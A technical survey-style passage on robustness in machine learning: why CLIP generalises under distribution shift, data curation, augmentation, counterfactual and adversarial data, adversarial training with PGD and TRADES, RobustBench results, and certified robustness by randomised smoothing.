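CLIP consists of two networks, which turn an image and a caption into vectors of length 1. Each training step takes $N$ captioned images and compares every image with every caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for the images is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale. A second term swaps the roles of images and captions. This contrastive loss is small when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the others. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

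*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested it on seven natural shifts from ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, far more than any earlier training method for ImageNet models.

Most of the advantage disappeared when OpenAI fitted CLIP to ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features and ImageNet's labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions, and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. By training on ImageNet's labels, the classifier may have learned correlations that hold only in ImageNet, though OpenAI said it could not confidently explain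 the result.

CLIP also did badly on images unlike anything in its training data. It classified 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels did. OpenAI found almost no similar images in the training set. The paper concludes that CLIP does little to address brittle generalisation and that its approach depends on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

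### Data, language or objective?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the usual line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

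To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against standard accuracy, both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting the image-and-text model with OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

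The reverse experiment kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues started with 14.8 million Flickr photographs already known to give CLIP some effective robustness when it was trained on them. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

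The two remaining candidates, prompts and contrastive training, had little effect. Changing the prompts increased effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the varied images explain nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly because they let developers use such images without labelling them by hand.

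The conclusion about the data has held up better than the one about language. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that training on captions does improve robustness. The model trained on ImageNet photographs with Flickr text also reached only about 31% accuracy on ImageNet, so the test could have missed a benefit that appears only in stronger models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* that more varied images improved both CLIP and ordinary classifiers, but that CLIP stayed ahead.

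### More sources can dilute robustness

No single source of training data was best on every test when Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared CLIP models trained on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

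A model trained on a mixture of two sources had lower effective robustness than one trained on the better source alone. With 7.5 million images each from Flickr and from LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, effective robustness was between the levels reached with 15 million images from each source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same effective robustness as the smaller mixture. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests why. If 20% of the animals in one source and 5% in the other stand on unusual backgrounds, an equal mixture has 12.5%, however large it is. Adding the second source to the first increases the total number of exceptions but makes the background a better predictor of the label.

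### Removing images that resemble the test

Another possible explanation for CLIP's success is that the web contains images much like those in the tests. OpenAI's check for near-copies did not rule this out, because a training sketch of a dog can help a model recognize a test sketch of a dog without being a copy of it.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found the picture in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. They measured similarity by the cosine between the image vectors of an existing CLIP model. For ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. The trend among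 ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy, so the CLIP model still led by about 30 points.

The removal left many other drawings in place. A sketch of a cat could stay if it was not too close to any test image, and it might help with sketches of dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics. To remove the whole category, the team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only images classified with high confidence. This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The team also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two. The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests after training on 57 million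 images.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs would probably not make up for it. This overturns the most natural reading of the 2023 result, because much of the lead that CLIP kept in that study came from other drawings in its training data.

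The correction does not apply to every shift. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as the one trained on the unfiltered web. Training on varied photographs therefore seems to help with new photographs, and the same seems true of drawings.

### When partial coverage creates a shortcut

Kempf and colleagues controlled the mixture more finely. They trained CLIP models on a base of mostly natural photographs, added pictures in other styles, and tested whether the models could recognise sketches of a fixed set of classes. The training sets were similar in size.

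| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| None in other styles | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

More varied training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though it included no sketches. Adding sketches of some classes then lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to assume that any sketch shows one of the classes it had already seen sketched. The test sketches all showed other classes, so this assumption was wrong for every one of them. When the training sketches instead showed objects that were not among the possible answers, the assumption could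 do no harm and accuracy rose.

The models in these experiments still failed on quick, schematic doodles after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues traced this failure to a lack of shared features inside the network, which processed the doodles largely separately from other images.

Web data also introduce misleading cues of their own. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP models responded strongly to the wrong thing. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and others from text in the image. CLIP was less affected than linear classifiers by ordinary spurious correlations, but much more affected by ambiguous words and text in images. These failures are also hard to diagnose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark on which CLIP's errors had been attributed to backgrounds, and attributed them instead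 to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes.

### Augmentation

Augmentation is an easier way to make a cue unreliable. It alters training examples without changing the correct answer, for instance by cropping images, changing their colours or covering part of them. If half the cows in a training set appear with the grass blurred out, a model can't use the grass to identify all of them.

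A developer who doesn't know which cue to remove can let the model's own behaviour choose. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search each training image for the regions whose removal pushes the model towards a rival class. For a goose, the rival might be a coot. The search adds one region at a time, picking the one that moves the model furthest towards the rival, and rejects masks that would destroy the image's meaning. The method then fills the chosen regions with blurred or average colour and trains on both versions, with the original label $y$:

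$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),y),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $\lambda$ here sets its weight. With a CLIP image network, Chen and colleagues report gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R.

The method hides whatever feature the model relies on, even if it's a good one. If the model recognises swans by their heads, the method covers the heads so that the model also learns necks and wings. This makes the model less dependent on any one cue, but doesn't identify which cues are spurious. In the cow and camel data, the method could cover the animal as easily as the grass.

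Augmentation often protects only against the kind of change used in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with coloured geometric patterns laid over half the images. The networks then handled patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not patterns in new colours. Testing only new shapes would have suggested that the networks had learned to ignore such patterns altogether.

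### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair contains two examples that differ only in the property that decides the label. For the cow and camel classifier, an editor would replace the cow in a photograph with a camel and leave the grass unchanged. Every background then appears equally often with both labels, so it doesn't help predict the label.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this idea to language. In one of its tasks, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must predict whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who write these examples have habits such as using "not" for contradictions. Crowdworkers edited either sentence just enough to change the correct label. When they edited the premise,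 the same hypothesis appeared with different labels.

A model that saw only hypotheses was right 69% of the time after ordinary training, and 44% after training on the original and edited examples together. The shortcut had lost most of its value. For models that saw both sentences, the effect depended on the test:

| Training examples | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
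| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300, all ordinary | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000, all ordinary | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

On tests with edited premises, training on 8,300 examples that included counterfactuals worked better than training on sixty times as many examples without them. But the tests came from the same editing process as the training data, so they are not good evidence of performance on unfamiliar data.

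The results on other data are mixed. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) tested models on MultiNLI, which draws on different kinds of text. Adding human-edited examples to the original ones raised average accuracy from 54.3% to 63.5% for the language model BERT and from 67.9% to 71.0% for the stronger RoBERTa, but it also made the training set about five times larger. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared training sets of similar size and found that edited examples had no advantage over ordinary ones. On some tests designed to be difficult, the edited data made models less robust.

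*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation, which also applies to the animal example. Suppose the editors always turn a cow into a camel by adding a hump and leave the horns, neck and legs unchanged. Those features then appear with both labels, just as the grass does, so real evidence looks spurious and a model trained on the edits learns to look for little besides a hump. The paper shows this effect in a linear model with several robust features when the edits change only some of them.

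Looser edits should help if narrow edits are the problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely and reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained with these rewrites beat those trained with crowdsourced edits on most out-of-distribution tests, but the crowdsourced edits led to better results on counterfactuals written by people. Freer rewriting changes more of the features that actually determine sentiment, but it can also change features that should stay the same.

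### Examples that fool the current model

A developer can pay people to find a model's mistakes instead of guessing which cue it uses. In Adversarial NLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2019, a worker received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that made the current model answer wrongly. Other people checked that the label was right. The researchers added these examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and started again, for three rounds in all. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the third round's test examples from about 22% to 44%. The 22% is below the 33% that guessing would give because the test contains only examples that a similar model had answered wrongly.

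Questions written to fool a model may not resemble those it meets in use. In 2021 Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on question answering, in which some workers tried to fool a model and others wrote ordinary questions about the same passages. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied set of out-of-domain tests. Collecting data over more rounds may overcome this. In 2022 Eric Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds, and models trained on their adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary data. Developers of AI agents use the same cycle with varied attacks, which a later section covers.

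### Generated images

Image generators can supply cases that are rare or expensive to photograph, such as a camel in a meadow. The counterfactual distillation in the previous section used edited images this way.

Generated images come from a different distribution than real ones, however. In 2023 Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images from a generator they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. These networks reached 69.2% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.4% for networks trained on real images. Training on both raised accuracy to 78.2%. A generator can also reproduce the correlations in its own training data, for example by showing most cows on grass unless the prompt specifies another setting.

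Even when generated images help, real photographs may work as well or better. In 2024 Scott Geng and colleagues compared generated images with relevant real photographs retrieved from the generator's training data. The photographs did at least as well on every task the researchers tested.

### Removing the examples that teach the shortcut

Deleting examples can raise the share of exceptions without new data. Subsampling, described in the previous section, does this but requires group labels. In another case, from Kempf and colleagues' table, leaving out the sketches that suggested the wrong rule raised accuracy from 28.1% to 30.1%.

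AFLite, a method that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no group labels. It repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and deletes the held-out examples that they predict most reliably. In 2020, Ronan Le Bras and colleagues found that model accuracy on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind the counterfactual experiments, fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, while people still did well. Models trained on filtered data generalised better to several out-of-distribution tests.

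A filter that removes easy examples cannot distinguish those that contain a shortcut from those whose core feature is unusually clear. It may delete the clearest pictures of cows along with those that are easy because of the grass behind them. It also tends to keep mislabelled examples, which are hard to predict because their labels are wrong. Deleting examples also fails if the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, because no subset then contains an exception. Filtering can instead act on features inside each image, as in the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt using a robust network. Inoculation prompting, which a later section covers, keeps the misleading examples and changes the instructions that come with them.

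### Quantity and curation in 36 vision models

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 published image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet photographs by changing their colours, covering them with geometric patterns, pasting in other objects or adding standard corruptions, and also used the renditions in ImageNet-R. Attack success rate was the share of initially correct images that the model misclassified after the change. (Renditions have no unaltered originals, so the researchers estimated their rate from accuracy on comparable photographs.)

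Across the models, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, while ten times as many parameters went with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between the two quantities was 0.59. When the researchers fitted both together, they got

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

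where ASR is the success rate in per cent. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images covers 4.3 factors of ten. The first fit associates that with a drop of 13 points, and the joint fit with a drop of only 2. The joint fit is the fairer estimate of what data contribute at a fixed model size, although 36 models with different architectures and training methods cannot isolate it well.

The largest version of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million selected images without labels, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. The SigLIP models came close but didn't match it, even though they were trained on about 155 times as many images from the web and the best of them had about as many parameters. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the quality of web data.

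This is reasonable evidence that selection can substitute for volume, but selection also brings training data closer to the test. Meta chose many of DINOv2's images for their similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet, and the altered test photographs came from ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues matched training data to tests on purpose in 2023, keeping the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet-based tests. CLIP trained on those images did about as well on the six tests as CLIP trained on 200 million. A collection chosen to resemble one set of tests may have no advantage on others.

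These attacks also differ from those in the earlier section on tiny changes because they altered the images visibly and didn't use the models' gradients or other internal information. Their success rates therefore resemble error rates under natural and synthetic shifts, and don't measure how well the models would withstand an attacker who searches for the worst small change.

### Pretraining on data close to the task

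Two studies from 2026 complicate the expectations that real data prepare a model for real shifts better than artificial data do, and that satellite images prepare it for satellite tasks better than everyday photographs do.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that predict one column of a table from the others. The models predicted loan repayment, high levels of lead in children's blood and voter turnout, under shifts in label frequencies, household poverty and region. They were scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Models that the study classes as pretrained on real data had a median out-of-distribution score of about 0.78, against 0.77 for those pretrained on synthetic tables. But their scores fell more under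 shift, by 0.019 on average against 0.012. Their higher scores under shift therefore came from better performance in general, as the accuracy-on-the-line results would suggest.

The study's grouping of models weakens its comparison between real and synthetic data. It places TabFM in the real-data group, although its own text describes TabFM's training data as synthetic. TabPFN v2 is also in that group, and its developers say its training data is synthetic too. The finding that every model lost accuracy under shift doesn't depend on this grouping.

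The satellite study, *Beyond Accuracy* by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), makes a cleaner comparison. They froze 16 pretrained image networks, trained the same kind of small classifier on top of each, and simulated clouds and other atmospheric and sensor problems in the test images. On four classification datasets, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were about as accurate on clean images as those pretrained on ImageNet, and their performance was no more stable on the degraded images.

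The satellite networks were also more overconfident. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for both groups on clean images. Under heavy simulated cloud, it grew to 0.44 for the satellite networks and 0.25 for the others. The satellite networks lost just as much of the information needed for the task under corruption as the others did, so the fact that their internal representations changed less doesn't show that they were more robust.

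The principle at the start of this section suggests one reason familiar subject matter may not be enough. A million clear satellite images show many fields and rivers, but none with cloud hiding the cue that identifies them. Lehmann and colleagues did not test whether adding such images to pretraining would help. They tried to repair the confidence estimates afterwards, but neither rescaling the outputs nor averaging several classifiers counteracted the damage. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

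## How far does adversarial training get, and what does it cost?

Augmentation mostly protects a model against the kinds of change that its developers thought of. In adversarial training, the model's own gradients choose the change. Before each update, a search looks for an alteration of the training image that raises the current model's loss, and the model then learns from the altered image with its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a one-step version in 2014. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard defence by applying the worst-case objective for adversarial inputs to the training set and attacking each image in many small steps:

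$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

The condition under the maximum means that no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

### The training loop

Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so projected gradient descent approximates it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps with a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255, which is common practice on CIFAR-10. For each batch of images, the loop runs as follows.

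1. Start from a training image $x$ with label $y$ and add a random change $\delta$ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every input value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed range, so that no value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
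5. Compute the loss on the altered image and update the model's parameters to reduce it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. Take an input value at brightness level 100, and ignore the random start. Four steps in the same direction bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Ten steps cover 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two ends of the range, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point.

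Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, even though the alteration depends on the model. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this. If the attack has found the single worst change, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the ordinary loss at that change. Real attacks find the worst change only approximately, so the justification is approximate too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much compute.

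For a linear classifier, the worst permitted change lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where the $w_i$ are the weights. In the earlier example of a fragile feature, the class shifted each input value only 0.01 from the average. Raising the weight on one of these values by a small $h$ adds $0.01h$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract $0.031h$. Adversarial training therefore drives that weight to zero, while a value that differed by 0.1 could keep its weight.

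### TRADES

The basic objective trains only on altered images and gives the developer no direct control over clean accuracy. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which separates the two goals. They split a classifier's robust error into its ordinary errors and its boundary errors, which are images that it classifies correctly until someone alters them. The training loss has a term for each:

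$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized when perturbing the input changes its predictions.

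Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. Its clean loss is 0.105 and its divergence is 0.368. A second model gives 0.7 on both images, so its clean loss is 0.357 and its divergence is zero. With $\beta=0.5$, the first model has the lower total loss, 0.289 against 0.357. With $\beta=5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the first model's total rises to 1.95, while the second's stays at 0.357. The two totals are equal at a $\beta$ of about 0.68.

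On RobustBench, the public leaderboard, the original network by Madry and colleagues has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, and a TRADES network of the same size has 84.9% and 53.1%. Much of this gain may come from when training stopped. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical run in which robust test accuracy peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls significantly as training continues, a pattern called robust overfitting. In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that stopping near the peak gave the basic method about the same robustness as TRADES and other refinements. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on robustness testing, also cites evidence that TRADES causes gradient masking at some settings, which can make attacks look weaker than they are.

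### Generated images as extra data

Overfitting suggests that 50,000 training images are too few for this task, and the most successful remedy has been to generate more. A diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 images produces millions of new ones, and the classifier then trains adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generated images for every real one. A network they trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

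The generator probably helps because a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has little opportunity to memorise its response to attacks on that image. The generator cannot add information about cats and ships beyond what its own training images contain.

Adversarial training can also use a diffusion model's internal features. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a loss term that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards a diffusion model's representation of the same image. They report better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A simple classifier trained on the diffusion features withstood very small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

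### Where image classifiers stand

The following results are from RobustBench, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. WideResNet is a family of image networks, and the two numbers in each network's name give its depth and width.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Original adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
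| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Later recipe without extra images (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With 50 million generated images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| With 300 million generated images (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row shows the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues. It classifies 93.7% of test images correctly before the attack and 73.7% afterwards, so one image in five is a boundary error.

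Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a different leader, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. That model is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in its internal features. RobustBench also lists an adaptive attack that replaces MeanSparse with an approximation when computing gradients. It cuts robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. RobustBench's results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, follow the same pattern. MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the adaptive attack cut it to 42.25%. The best-supported record on CIFAR-10 is therefore 73.71%, from 2024, the same year as the newest models in Bunzel's comparison.

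Developers have also applied adversarial training to models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three such models under image attacks. The models' average scores on four tests were 1.0 with no adversarial training, 20.1 with a moderate amount and 61.5 with a lot.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

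$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constants are fitted, and $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

The fit indicated that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat the previous record network of 267 million by about one point. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

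Part of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. Using their own answers and those of GPT-4, a language model that can read images, they judged 727 of these invalid. Some of the invalid images no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the reviewers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned a picture of one thing into a plausible picture of another. Assuming the reviewers would have classified all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%.

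Such images no longer count as adversarial examples. A limit of 8/255 is too large for small images that lie close to another class, which is the problem with fixed distances that Hornischer raises. With the invalid images excluded, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, still 17 points below the estimate of 96.5% for people.

The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but both are rough. One is an extrapolation far beyond any training run, and the other is based on three researchers. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.5% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack on their own vision.

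### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and permitted change | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against matched network | Exact matches only |
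|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

For about half the models, Bunzel could not find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, so he used a related one. At least one of the substitute accuracies seems to be wrong. The top CIFAR-100 model scores 75.13%, which the study lists as 20.21 points below its substitute. This implies that the substitute scores 95.34%, the same figure the study gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. For CIFAR-100, the 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore more credible than the 17.5.

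These averages include models from 2018 onwards, and recent ones lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The loss looks larger when compared with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly six points above the most robust network. A developer who has no reason to expect attacks would lose those six points without any benefit.

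### Why should robustness cost accuracy?

One explanation is that ordinary classifiers get some of their accuracy from predictive but fragile features, which a robust classifier has to give up. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that this can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, however much data the developer has. In their setup, each example has one robust feature that is right 95% of the time and many fragile features that together predict the label almost perfectly. The attacker cannot change the robust feature but can make the fragile ones look exactly as they would for the other class.

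Consider a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The robust cue misleads it on 5% of examples and it may err on only 1%, so it has to overrule that cue in at least 80% of the cases where the cue is wrong. Now the attacker takes an example on which the robust cue is right and reverses the fragile ones. The result looks exactly like an example from the other class with a misleading robust cue, and the classifier overrules the cue again, this time wrongly. Its robust accuracy can be at most 19%. In general, if the robust cue is right with probability $p$ and the clean error is at most $\delta$,

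$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier that uses only the robust cue gets 95% with or without the attack, so the developer must choose between the two.

The theorem rules nothing out when the robust cue is reliable enough. At $p=0.999$ and a clean error of 1%, for example, the bound exceeds 100%. Whether real photographs resemble the model is therefore an empirical question. People recognise most objects accurately and are hard to fool with tiny changes, which suggests that many photographs contain very good robust cues that current networks fail to learn.

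A second explanation is that robust cues take more data to learn. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with $d$ input values. For some versions of this problem, one labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for high robust accuracy grows almost as fast as $\sqrt d$. For 3,072 values, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. A classifier fitted to few examples has a small error in each of its weights, and an attacker can choose a change to the input that lines up with all of these errors.

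Extra data can help distinguish the two explanations, because under a fixed trade-off it should eventually stop raising clean and robust accuracy together. In the RobustBench table, the WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images scores 8.0 points higher in clean accuracy and 13.6 points higher in robust accuracy than the other WideResNet-70-16. Their training recipes also differ in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole gain. Still, the results fit a shortage of data better than a hard limit, at least up to the accuracy that networks have reached so far.

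Some of the lost clean accuracy can also be recovered without better training. MixedNUTS, another RobustBench entry, combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. Compared with the best single network, it gains 1.5 points on unaltered images but loses four under attack.

### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new one that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the total length of the alteration is below

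$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this is

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64.$$

The earlier formula for errors in noise gives the same number for an error rate of 10%, but it was derived for a flat boundary of $f$. A flat boundary is the worst case here, because if 90% of the noisy copies are right, moving the image reduces that share fastest when the boundary is flat. Moving the image 0.64 straight towards a flat boundary lowers the share to 50%. With any other boundary, the share after a move of that length is at least 50%, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how $f$ works inside.

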